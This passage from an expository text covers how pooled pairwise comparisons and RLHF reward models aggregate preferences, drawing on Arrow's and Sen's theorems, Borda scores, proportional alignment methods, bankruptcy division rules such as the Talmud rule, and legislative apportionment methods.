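Allowing respondents to report indecision made learning much faster. Flanigan and Si measured error as the sum of the differences between the true and learned weights, which is at most 2. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. When respondents had to choose, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though they followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When the learner discarded every question the respondent could not decide, the error was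 0.34. Having respondents distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference.

"Undecided" is a useful answer because it limits the weights from both sides. If a respondent is torn, neither candidate can be far ahead, whereas choosing one candidate shows that the evidence probably favours that candidate, but not by how much.

The simulations probably overstate the benefit for real surveys. The artificial respondents reported indifference without error whenever they were undecided, but real people might choose "undecided" to avoid thinking, as Flanigan and Si point out. The gains may also be smaller if the learner cannot choose its questions. The forced-choice learner did better when indecision was most extreme, although this assumes that people can resolve even severe indecision as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

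The main limitation for fairness across cases is that every priority in the simulations was perfectly separable, since each concerned a feature of the chosen candidate. The results show that "undecided" answers help a learner find the weights on such features, but not that they help it find egalitarianism or proportionality.

Suppose, for example, that the respondent with the 55 per cent target looks at the largest gains, which are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b. As in the first set of simulations, this person feels torn whenever one side leads by less than a quarter of the total evidence. Here a leads by only a fifth of the total. With $\beta = 10$, the person reports being torn about 61 per cent of the time, picks a 38 per cent of the time and picks b 1 per cent of the time.

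A designer who saw these answers would at least know the choice was difficult. But a learner limited to separable priorities can fit them just as well with weights of 0.6 on a reason to favour a and 0.4 on a reason to favour b. It would then choose aa, as before.

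## What is lost when many people's comparisons are pooled

So far, a single respondent has answered all the questions. Real preference data usually come from many people, and designers usually pool the answers before fitting a model. Pooling loses additional information, even if the system will handle only one case and produce one output.

Fairness here concerns how an output distributes benefits among the people consulted. Participants in the kidney surveys judged what should happen to other people, but users who compare a chatbot's replies are also affected by what it learns.

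In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) compare two responses. One is worth 2 to everyone, and the other is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but an egalitarian prefers the first because it leaves nobody below 2. A vote between them splits evenly. It would also split evenly if both responses were worth 2 to everyone and people picked at random, but then an egalitarian would have no reason to prefer either.

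### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. The procedure has to work for every possible combination of individual rankings, and it also has to satisfy four requirements:

- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers P to Q, the group ranking puts P above Q.
- *Transitivity*: if the group ranking puts P above Q and Q above R, it puts P above R.
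- *No dictator*: there is nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of P and Q depends only on how each person ranks P against Q.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets them all. (His independence condition shares its name with Luce's axiom but is a different requirement.)

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) gives an example of the difficulty. Of the people ranking three AI responses, 30 per cent choose the order P, Q, R, 45 per cent choose Q, R, P, and 25 per cent choose R, P, Q. Q wins if only first places count. If R, which has the fewest first places, drops out and its supporters move to their next choice, P wins with 55 per cent. (Mishra's text swaps these two winners.) Majority voting on each pair gives no ranking, because 55 per cent prefer P to Q, 75 per cent Q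 to R, and 70 per cent R to P.

The *Borda rule* avoids the cycle by giving each response two points for a first place and one for a second. Per 100 people, Q gets 120 points, R gets 95 and P gets 85. If everyone then moves R to the bottom without changing how they rank P and Q, P gets 155 points and Q gets 145, so the group ranking of P and Q reverses. The Borda rule therefore breaks independence, though it meets Arrow's other conditions.

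A standard proof of the theorem uses the same three rankings. Suppose the pooled ranking puts P above Q whenever every member of some group does, even if everyone else ranks Q above P. Let the group's members rank P, Q, R, and let everyone else put Q above both P and R. The pooled ranking then has P above Q by assumption and Q above R by Pareto, so it has P above R by transitivity. The others could rank P and R either way, so by independence the pooled ranking puts P above R whenever the group's members do, however everyone else ranks the two. Similar steps show that the group decides every pair.

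We can split this all-powerful group into two parts. The first part ranks P, Q, R, the second ranks Q, R, P, and everyone outside the group ranks R, P, Q. The whole group prefers Q to R, so Q is above R in the result. If P is also above R, the first part has prevailed alone, since nobody else prefers P to R. If P is not above R, then Q is above P, and the second part has prevailed alone, since nobody else prefers Q to P. Either way, a smaller group has all the power. Everyone together has all the power by the Pareto condition, so repeated splitting eventually leaves one person, the dictator.

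### Finding the worst-off person

Egalitarians face a more basic problem than Arrow's, because rankings do not reveal who is worst off. Suppose Ada prefers response Q and Ben prefers response P. Here are two ways their levels of welfare might look:

| | P | Q | Response that is better for the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada 1, Ben 9 under P | Ada 1, Ben 9 | Ada 2, Ben 8 | Q |
| Ada 8, Ben 2 under P | Ada 8, Ben 2 | Ada 9, Ben 1 | P |

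Each person has the same ranking in both rows and prefers their favoured response by the same amount, 1. But egalitarianism favours Q in one row and P in the other. No procedure that uses only rankings can get both rows right, even if it gives up independence, as the Borda rule does.

Amartya Sen examined this missing information in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He showed that Arrow's result still holds when people report how strongly they prefer one option to another, if there is no common scale for comparing those strengths between people. But if levels of welfare are comparable between people, so that "Ada is worse off than Ben" has a definite meaning, then leximin, which is maximin with a tie-breaker, satisfies Arrow's other conditions. It is transitive, it follows unanimous preferences, and it has no dictator because it ignores who has which level of welfare. It also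 satisfies independence, because ranking P and Q requires only people's levels under P and Q, so the values for R in the table don't affect that ranking.

Two papers from the 1970s explain why this approach leads to leximin. Peter Hammond (1976) added an equity condition for disputes between two people when nobody else is affected. If one of them is worse off under both options, the ranking should favor the option that is better for that person. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) assumed that only welfare levels can be compared between people, that people's identities do not matter, and that unaffected people do not influence the ranking (person separability). Together with independence and a strong form of Pareto, these conditions leave only leximin and its mirror image, which puts the best-off person first and is ruled out by a minimal concern for equity.

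So independence does not block egalitarianism by itself. The obstacle is the lack of any comparison between people's levels. (Maximising average welfare needs a different comparison, between the sizes of people's gains and losses.)

Mishra applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and train a language model to score well on it. He concludes that no unique voting rule lets people train an AI model democratically, with everyone treated the same. He recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use and build models for particular groups of users instead of one for everybody.

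This overstates what the theorem shows. The Borda rule treats all voters alike, so a developer who gives up independence can still treat people equally. The theorem also assumes that the procedure uses only rankings and must work for every combination of them. Majority voting produces no cycles if, for instance, the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Mishra's stronger claim, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, relies on a different theorem, by Sen, about a conflict between Pareto and people's right to decide private matters, such as the colour of their own walls. Sen's theorem has no bearing on who is worst off.

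### What a pooled score model computes

RLHF has an implicit voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation behind this result to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's.

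Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and count a response compared with itself as a tie. The Borda score of $y$ is the average of $P(y \succ z)$ over all $m$ responses $z$. Assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate, freely adjustable score $V$ for each response. At the best fit, the slope of the likelihood is zero for every score, which means

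$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_z P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_z \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V(y)-V(z))}}.$$

The left-hand side is the Borda score. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $V(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher fitted score.

In Mishra's example the model therefore ranks Q first, then R, then P. It predicts that about 38 per cent of people prefer P to Q, although 55 per cent do. Some developers replace the answers for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the implicit rule then counts how many majority contests each response wins. P, Q and R win one each, so they tie, and the size of each minority no longer affects the result.

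The Borda rule's failure of independence matters in practice because a language model can produce any number of versions of the same answer. Suppose we add two paraphrases of P to the example, and everyone regards all three versions as equivalent. Q beats each version of P 45 per cent of the time and beats R 75 per cent of the time, so its score is 3 × 0.45 + 0.75 = 2.10. R beats each version of P 70 per cent of the time and beats Q 25 per cent of the time, so its score is 3 × 0.70 + 0.25 = 2.35. R now ranks first, although nobody's opinion has changed. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work is covered in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, fix this by giving less weight to responses that have many near neighbours, but someone must still decide how similar responses have to be to count as near.

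Borda scores can also diverge from average welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to each of the 20 per cent of users who need it and −1 to each of the other 80 per cent, because it wastes their time. Including it raises average welfare by 1.2, but 80 per cent of users prefer the answer without it. The pooled model therefore learns to leave it out, which harms the users with the most to lose.

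Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons of this kind, however many there are. An algorithm can recover it in favourable conditions, for example if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The Pell Grant breaks that condition because a few users value it far more than the rest do.

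Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so they cannot score each response independently. This restriction can make them violate even the Pareto condition. An earlier result showed that a reward model that is linear in its features may rank one response above another that everyone prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the problem persists even for polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width, given suitable limits on their parameters. Disputed comparisons pull the fit in one direction, which can give the wrong sign to a small difference that everyone agrees on. In an idealised setting, the paper restores the condition for linear models by spreading the comparisons evenly over all directions.

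### One answer from each person, or two

Ge and colleagues show that pooled comparisons can identify average welfare under stronger assumptions than those in the Pell Grant example, if the questions can be chosen freely. In their model, each response has $d$ features, written as a vector $\phi$. Each person has a *type*, a vector $\theta$ of length 1 that describes how much they like or dislike each feature. The person's benefit from the response is $\theta \cdot \phi$. A person's choice between two responses depends only on $q$, the direction from the second response's feature vector to the first's. The person picks the first response if $\theta \cdot q$ is positive.

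The average benefit of a response is $\bar\theta \cdot \phi$, where $\bar\theta$ is the average type, so a designer who wants to maximise average welfare only needs to know $\bar\theta$. One question per person is enough for this. The designer asks each person about a random direction and records $q$ if they pick the first response and zero otherwise.

With two features, a type can be pictured as a compass direction. A person whose type points north says yes to every direction in the northern half of the circle. The eastward and westward parts cancel, so the average of everything written down points north and has length $1/\pi$. By the same symmetry, a person of any type $\theta$ contributes $c_d\,\theta$ on average, where $c_d$ is a known constant that depends only on the number of features, $d$. Averaging over everybody and dividing by $c_d$ gives the average type, $\bar\theta$. The number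 of people required for a given error grows in proportion to $d$, and halving the error takes four times as many people.

Some kinds of inequality cannot be detected from the same answers. Suppose half of one population has types close to due east and half close to due west, while another population is split evenly between types close to north and south. Any question divides both populations evenly, because for every person who says yes, someone with the opposite type says no. A response one step to the east gives about +1 to half of the east–west population and about −1 to the other half, but almost 0 to everyone in the north–south population. The average is zero in both.

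Ge and colleagues consider a designer who takes average welfare and subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ times the standard deviation of people's benefits. The response scores $-\alpha$ in the east–west population and about 0 in the other. To calculate the penalty, the designer needs the *second moment* of the types, the average of $\theta\theta^\top$. One comparison per person is not enough to identify it.

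Two comparisons per person can. Ask everyone about north-east and then south-east. A person whose type points east says yes both times, and one whose type points west says no both times. In the north–south population, everybody gives one yes and one no. Each question on its own still splits both populations evenly, but the two answers from each person always match in one population and never match in the other. In general,

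$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta\theta^\top\big] = \frac{1}{c_d^2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{yes to } q_1 \text{ and } q_2\}\; q_1 q_2^\top\Big],$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are independent random directions and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the person says yes to both and 0 otherwise.

Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of types. Single answers determine all the odd moments (the first, the third and so on). Each even moment is an average of products that split into two odd factors, and two answers from the same person supply one factor each. However, the upper bound on the number of people needed is much larger when each person answers only two questions. With ten features, the bound for estimating the fourth moment contains a factor of 100 if each person answers four questions and about 380 trillion if each answers two. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need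 far fewer people.

One *graded* comparison per person also works. The designer asks whether the first response is better than the second by more than some threshold, instead of only asking which is better. With a threshold of one half, half of the east–west population says yes to the step east, and nobody in the north–south population does. Ge and colleagues prove that this method identifies the distribution for almost every threshold, and that any threshold between 0 and 1 is enough to identify the first two moments. They do not give a sample size.

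### Indifferent or evenly split

Each type in this model always answers the same question the same way. Real people sometimes change their answers, and Ge and colleagues extend their results to answers that vary randomly according to a Bradley–Terry model. When answers vary this way, asking the same person a question repeatedly can distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one.

Return to the two responses that each got half the vote. If everyone is indifferent and picks at random, a person's second answer matches the first half the time. If half the people firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other, the answers always match. More generally, let $p_i$ be the chance that person $i$ picks the first response, and suppose these chances average one half over the population. The probability that two independent answers from the same person agree is

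$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2\big] = \tfrac12 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

Suppose the pooled answers to a comparison split evenly between two options. The variance across people in the probability of choosing the first option is 0 if everyone is indifferent and ¼ if everyone has a firm preference. If each person answers the comparison twice, independently, and the two answers agree 80 per cent of the time, the variance is 0.15.

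Repeating questions has limits because people may remember their first answer and stick to it. A mild preference can also produce answers as steady as a strong one, so the variance measures how divided people's choices are, not how much they stand to gain or lose.

Fitting a more elaborate model to single answers can detect some mixtures of people or criteria, but not all. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that gives each reply a range of scores, described by a mean and a variance, instead of a single score. They tested it on a public dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they pooled the two. However, if every comparison splits people evenly, the method cannot detect a mixture,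 because equal means predict an even split whatever the variances are.

### The assumptions that make people comparable

The result about average welfare is compatible with Sen's point that preferences alone do not put people on a common scale, because Ge and colleagues supply the scale themselves. They give every type length 1, since rankings do not change when a person's utilities all grow by the same factor. This fixes how much one person's gain counts against another's. A user who cares ten times as much as everyone else about everything, including the Pell Grant, has the same type as a milder user with the same tastes.

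The model also sets everyone's benefit to zero for a response with no features. This rules out shifts such as adding 7 to all of Ada's levels, which would not change any of her answers but could change who is worst off. Two comparisons per person therefore identify the spread of benefit on a scale that the designer has chosen, and further comparisons cannot show whether that scale is the right one.

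It also matters whether people can be asked about any direction. Halpern and colleagues show that if people answer with Bradley–Terry noise, the vote on one fixed pair of responses does not determine which is better on average. For example, if everyone finds the first response better by 1, 73 per cent of people will pick it. The vote will be the same if 83 per cent find it better by 2 and 17 per cent find it worse by 12, but the first response is then worse on average by 0.38. Ge and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because their result combines answers about many directions and does not allow stakes to vary so widely. They regard learning from a limited set of questions as an important open problem.

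### Measures of disagreement

Some designers want to know how divided people are before deciding anything. In *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (May 2026), Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues work out which measures of disagreement can be calculated from pooled pairwise comparisons. They compare two populations that rank three options. In one, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, one camp ranks the options P, Q, R and the opposing camp ranks them R, Q, P.

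| | All six rankings equally common | Two opposed camps |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring the first option in any pair | ½ | ½ |
| Agreement index | 0 | 0 |
| Share ranking P first | ⅓ | ½ |
| Variance of P's rank | ⅔ | 1 |
| Variance of Q's rank | ⅔ | 0 |
| Divisiveness of P | 4/3 | 2 |

The *agreement index* averages the majority margins over all pairs. It needs only pairs, so it cannot separate the two populations. *Rank variance* measures how widely an option's position varies between people. *Divisiveness* compares an option's standing among people who prefer it to some rival with its standing among people who prefer the rival. Both need to know how often each option comes first in a set of three. For rank variance, the formula is

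$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \sum_{b} p_{ab}(1-p_{ab}) + \sum_{b \neq c}\big(p_{abc} - p_{ab}\,p_{ac}\big),$$

where $p_{ab}$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $p_{abc}$ is the share who rank $a$ first among the three. For P in the divided population, this gives ½ + 2(½ − ¼) = 1.

Finer measures of an option's ranks require first choices from larger sets, with four options for lopsidedness and five for a standard measure of extreme ranks. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that for any set size, some pair of populations looks identical in choices from sets up to that size but differs at the next size.

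They also identify two exceptions in which pairs are enough: the single-peaked case, where options lie along a line, and the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to larger menus. A designer who assumes that the whole population follows Plackett–Luce can calculate all of these measures from pairs, but that assumption already rules out the two opposed camps.

The information is lost when the designer separates each person's answers and counts only the votes on each pair, not when people answer pairwise questions. Someone ranks P first among three options exactly when they prefer P to both Q and R. If each person compares P with Q and P with R, and the designer keeps the two answers together, the share who choose P both times is $p_{PQR}$. Ge and colleagues note that developers of language models typically collect comparisons without recording who made them. In the kidney survey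 by Freedman and colleagues, by contrast, every participant answered all 28 questions, so the links between answers existed before the researchers fitted one set of scores to everybody.

### Estimating the size of each group

Even without those links, pooled pairs can bound how many people like each option best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use these bounds to design a system that gives each group of people with the same favourite its proportional share of the outputs. If 30 per cent of people like P best, the system should produce P about 30 per cent of the time. This form of proportionality counts only first choices.

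Pairs do not determine the group shares, as the two populations in the table show. But everyone whose favourite is P votes for P in every comparison, so P's group cannot be larger than P's smallest share of the vote against any rival. Call this upper limit $u_P$. The algorithm produces each option with a probability proportional to its limit:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In Mishra's example, the limits are 0.30 for P, 0.45 for Q and 0.25 for R. Both the limits and the true shares add up to 1, so each share must equal its limit. The algorithm recovers the groups perfectly and produces the responses in those proportions, whereas a system that always picks the response with the highest Bradley–Terry score would produce only Q.

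It does less well with the two opposed camps. All three limits are ½, so each option gets a probability of ⅓. P and R each get two-thirds of the share their supporters are due, and Q gets a third of the outputs although it is nobody's favourite.

Kim and colleagues prove that the method satisfies four conditions:

- *Monotonicity*: an option does not become less likely when people move it up their rankings.
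- *Pareto efficiency*: the system favours an option that everyone prefers to another.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: each group's favourite gets at least some guaranteed fraction of the group's share.
- *Population-bounded manipulability*: by misreporting its preferences, a group with share $w$ cannot push the probability of its favourite above $(w+1)/2$.

The guaranteed fraction is $1/\sum_j u_j$, which a designer can calculate from the data. It may be small when there are many options, because no method that relies on pooled pairs can guarantee a fraction above $2/M$ in every population with $M$ options. With twenty options, that limit is a tenth. Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, because a system cannot give minorities their share and still always choose an option that beats every other by a majority. The method has a setting that shifts it gradually from one aim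 to the other.

Kim and colleagues used film ratings to measure what is lost by making recommendations proportional. In each run, they drew 100,000 comparisons from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They recorded how often people preferred a method's recommendation to a random film, and the worst-served group's probability as a fraction of its share.

| Method | Preferred to a random film | Fraction of its share that the worst-served group gets |
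|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning (seeks a policy that no other beats in comparisons) | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 60% | 0.49 |

The limits averaged 0.19 per film, which Kim and colleagues consider meaningfully tight. But the true shares of 20 groups must average 0.05, so the limits add up to nearly four times the population. They guarantee each group only about a quarter of its share, although the worst-served group did better than that in practice.

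Results with a small language model were mixed. In an artificial task about favourite colours, with ten colours and 1,000 simulated people, the worst-served group got about 9 per cent of its share under the proportional method and almost nothing under the standard one. The proportional model's answers beat the original model's 62 per cent of the time, while the standard method's did so 86 per cent of the time. On a more realistic set of prompts, the proportional method raised the fraction of its share that the worst-served group got from 0.38 to 0.50 when the groups differed in preferred style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they differed in expertise. Another language model supplied the comparisons for those prompts and sorted the replies into groups, which added noise.

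A designer who knows which answers came from which person can protect the worst-off directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes a separate set of utilities for each person and shows how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual, with protecting the worst-off person as a special case. But a Bradley–Terry model measures each person's utilities relative to the noise in that person's own answers, so someone who answers erratically gets smaller fitted utilities than a steadier person with just as much at stake. The erratic person's losses then look smaller, and a limit on harm protects them less.

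## Which division rules can be rebuilt from two-person cases

The last section covered comparisons between pairs of options, but economists who study fair division also work with pairs of people. They first decide what is fair between two people, where intuitions are clearer, and then look for a rule that treats every pair in a larger group as that pair would be treated on its own. Sometimes exactly one rule does this, and sometimes none does.

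The standard setting is a *claims problem*, such as a bankruptcy, in which an estate must be divided among people whose claims total at least its value. A division rule divides the whole estate, giving each person an amount between zero and their full claim.

### Consistency and its converse

Suppose a rule has divided an estate and some of the claimants leave with their shares. The others pool their shares and apply the same rule to the smaller sum, using their original claims. The rule is *consistent* if this never changes anyone's share. Thomson (2011), in *Consistency and its converse*, describes this as a kind of robustness, because nobody has to revise a division after some people have collected their money. Nozick's deletion condition also has people leave with their holdings, but consistency tests a rule rather than a single distribution.

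A division rule is *conversely consistent* if it chooses a proposed division for the whole group whenever using the same rule to redivide each pair's combined shares leaves both people with what they had. Thomson finds this less compelling than consistency as a principle of fairness, but useful for calculation. Two-person problems are usually easier to solve, although a group of twenty has 190 pairs to check.

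The two conditions together give what Thomson calls the Elevator Lemma. If a consistent rule and a conversely consistent rule agree on every two-person problem, they agree for groups of any size. By consistency, the first rule's division for a large group gives each pair the shares it would choose if the pair were alone. The second rule would choose the same shares for every pair, so by converse consistency it chooses the same division for the group.

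If nobody's share shrinks when the estate grows, at most one division can pass all the pair checks. Suppose two different divisions of the same estate, A and B, both passed. Some person i would get more under A, and some person j would get more under B. If i and j together get at least as much under A as under B, then j cannot get less under A. If together they get less under A, then i cannot get more under A. Both cases contradict how i and j were chosen. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces this uniqueness result to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's 1985 work.

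### An estate of 200

The Mishna, the early rabbinic text at the core of the Talmud, discusses three creditors with claims of 100, 200 and 300. It gives these divisions:

| Estate | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The top row is an equal split and the bottom row is proportional to the claims, but the middle row is neither. According to *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*, scholars wrote about the underlying rule for some 1,500 years. Aumann and Maschler found that the *nucleolus*, a game theory solution that minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied group, gives exactly these numbers. As *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* points out, the nucleolus dates from 1969, so the rabbis must have reasoned differently.

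The simpler explanation uses a rule for two people called *concede-and-divide*. Each person concedes whatever part of the estate exceeds their own claim, and they split the rest equally. Applied to each pair's combined share of the estate of 200, it gives:

| Claims of the pair | Combined share | Conceded to the larger claimant | Split equally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 125 | 25 | 100 | 50 and 75 |
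| 100 and 300 | 125 | 25 | 100 | 50 and 75 |
| 200 and 300 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 75 and 75 |

Every pair gets back what it had. By the uniqueness argument, no other division of 200 would pass all three checks.

The *Talmud rule* produces these divisions for any number of people. If the estate is at most half the total claims, everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than half their claim. Here the half-claims are 50, 100 and 150, so the smallest claimant gets 50 and the others get 75 each. If the estate is larger, everyone gets half their claim, and the rule divides the rest so that losses on the other half are as equal as possible.

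Several other rules can divide the same estate differently. The *proportional rule* divides it in proportion to the claims. *Constrained equal awards* gives everyone the same amount, up to their full claim. *Constrained equal losses* takes the same amount off every claim, up to the whole claim. Under *random arrival*, claimants arrive in a random order and each takes their full claim or whatever is left. Each claimant's share is the average of what they would take over all possible orders.

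| Rule | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 | The first two alone, dividing their combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talmud | 50 | 75 | 75 | 50 and 75 |
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 33.3 and 66.7 |
| Constrained equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 and 66.7 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 | 0 and 50 |
| Random arrival | 33.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 50 and 66.7 |

Only random arrival cannot be rebuilt from two-person cases. In the group of three, the smallest claimant gets 100 if they arrive first, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise they get nothing, because either of the others would take the whole estate. Their average share is therefore 33.3. When only the first two claimants divide their combined 116.7, the smaller one arrives first half the time, so their average share rises to 50.

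For two people, random arrival and the Talmud rule both give the same answer as concede-and-divide. Supporters of the two rules would therefore agree on every two-person problem, although they would divide the estate of 200 differently. The rules still differ in larger groups. Thomson's 2014 survey reports that if there are many copies of each claimant and the estate grows to match, random arrival approaches the proportional division, here 33.3, 66.7 and 100 for each set of three. The Talmud rule still gives 50, 75 and 75.

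### Two-person rules with no extension

A reasonable rule for two people may be impossible to extend to three. For example, a judge who sees merit in both equal awards and equal losses might give each of two claimants the average of what those rules would give.

No division of the same estate of 200 among claims of 100, 200 and 300 follows the judge's rule for every pair. For claims of 100 and 300, the rule always gives the larger claimant three times as much as the smaller. For claims of 200 and 300, it gives the larger claimant 50 more, provided the two share at least 100. The only division that meets both requirements is 35.7, 57.1 and 107.1. But the claimants with claims of 100 and 200 then share 92.9, which the judge's rule would divide into 23.2 and 69.6 rather than 35.7 and 57.1.

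The same problem arises with uneven averages. Thomson proves that no weighted average of the two rules has a consistent extension unless one of them always gets all the weight. So a person who weighs two principles against each other could answer every two-person question carefully and still leave a designer with no consistent rule for three people.

Peyton Young's theorem of 1987 describes which rules survive. If a rule is consistent, changes continuously with the data, and gives people with equal claims equal shares, then it must take the form

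$$x_i = f(c_i, \lambda),$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s share, $c_i$ is their claim, and $\lambda$ is a single number common to everyone. The rule sets $\lambda$ so that the shares exactly use up the estate. For constrained equal awards, $f$ is the smaller of $c_i$ and $\lambda$. Every rule of this form is consistent, since the same $\lambda$ still works when some people leave with their shares.

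The political scientist Marek Kaminski showed how to build glass vessels for a given set of debts so that liquid poured into them divides according to the Talmud rule. The liquid settles at a common level, which corresponds to $\lambda$. Removing one vessel with its contents does not change the level in the others.

Rules for waiting lists can break consistency too. The US organ network once gave patients medical points plus a bonus for waiting time. The bonus was ten times the fraction of patients on the list who had waited no longer than they had. Suppose patients K, L, M and N, in order from longest wait to shortest, have 16, 21, 20 and 23 medical points. Their bonuses are 10, 7.5, 5 and 2.5, so L gets the first kidney with 28.5 points, followed by K with 26, N with 25.5 and M with 25. Once L leaves the list, the bonuses become 10 for K, 6.7 for M and 3.3 for N. M now leads with 26.7 points,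 followed by N with 26.3, and K has dropped from next in line to last with 26.

Nothing about K or M has changed. A respondent who agreed with this formula could not say which of them should come first without knowing who else was waiting. Giving points for months waited rather than place in the queue would solve the problem.

### Proportional seats

Seats in a legislature cannot be split, so a state with an exact share of 1.4 seats must get a whole number. *The Theory of Apportionment* (Balinski and Young, 1980) calls consistency *uniformity*. Because ties can occur, uniformity also requires that replacing a subgroup's result with a tied one give a tied result for the whole country.

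Suppose three states with populations of 1,400, 6,380 and 2,220 share ten seats. Their exact shares are 1.4, 6.38 and 2.22. *Hamilton's method* first rounds every share down, giving 1, 6 and 2, and then assigns the remaining seat to the state with the largest fraction. The smallest state gets it, so the result is 2, 6 and 2.

The first two states now have eight seats between them. On their own, their exact shares of eight would be 1.44 and 6.56, so Hamilton's method would give them 1 and 7. Removing the third state has reversed which of the two has the larger fraction. This can also happen when a country adds a state. When Oklahoma joined the United States in 1907, it got five new seats, but recalculating the whole House by Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from New York to Maine.

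*Webster's method* divides every state's population by the same number of people per seat, the *divisor*, and rounds to the nearest whole number. The divisor is chosen so that the seats add up to the right total. A divisor of 950 gives 1.47, 6.72 and 2.34, which round to 1, 7 and 2. If the first two states divide their 8 seats alone, they get 1 and 7 again, because the same divisor still works. The divisor has the same role as $\lambda$ in a claims problem.

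For two states, Hamilton's and Webster's methods both amount to ordinary rounding, so they can differ only in how they break a tie. Only one of them still treats each pair of states that way within a larger group. Random arrival and the Talmud rule also match in two-person cases, and again only one of them treats pairs the same way in a larger group.

Balinski and Young (1980) prove that a uniform method also never takes a seat from a state because the House has grown, provided it treats states alike and never puts states with equal populations more than one seat apart. Hamilton's method can take a seat this way. *On Huntington Methods of Apportionment* (Balinski and Young, 1977) recounts that a US census official found in 1881 that it gave Alabama eight seats in a House of 299 but seven in a House of 300.

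### Huntington's transfers

In the 1920s the Harvard mathematician Edward Huntington proposed judging an apportionment by comparing two states at a time. If moving a seat from the better-represented state to the other would reduce the inequality between them, the seat should move. An apportionment is finished when no such transfer is left.

Hamilton's result gives the smallest state 1.43 seats per thousand people and the largest 0.94, a gap of 0.49. Moving one seat from the smallest state to the largest changes these figures to 0.71 and 1.10. This narrows the gap to 0.38, so the seat moves and the result becomes 1, 7 and 2, the same as Webster's. Balinski and Young show that, in general, an apportionment passes the test for every pair of states exactly when it is a Webster apportionment.

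The result depends, however, on how one measures inequality. The same two states start with 700 and 1,063 people per seat, a gap of 363. The transfer would widen that gap to 489, so by this measure the seat stays where it is. Huntington preferred relative differences, which also leave the seat in place, but narrowly. Before the transfer, one state has 52 per cent more people per seat than the other, and afterwards the difference would be 54 per cent.

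Balinski and Young count sixteen ways of writing down the inequality between two states. Huntington found that four of them are unworkable and that the rest lead to one of five methods, including Webster's. One of the unworkable tests compares the ratio of two states' seats with the ratio of their populations, putting the better-represented state on top in both. Balinski and Young give the example of populations of 762, 534 and 304 sharing sixteen seats, where every apportionment allows another improving transfer. Starting from 8, 5 and 3, for instance, the transfers go round in a circle:

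| Seats | Transfer | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 3 | Largest state to middle state | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| 7, 6, 3 | Middle state to smallest state | 0.243 | 0.231 |
| 7, 5, 4 | Smallest state to largest state | 0.172 | 0.160 |

The last transfer restores 8, 5 and 3. Each transfer makes the two states involved more equal by this measure, but the process never ends.

The workable tests also cannot guarantee that every state gets its exact share rounded up or down. Suppose a large state with 20,200 people and three small states with 1,600 each share 25 seats. The exact shares are 20.2 seats for the large state and 1.6 for each small one. Webster's method gives the large state 19 seats and each small state 2, so the large state gets 1.2 seats less than its exact share.

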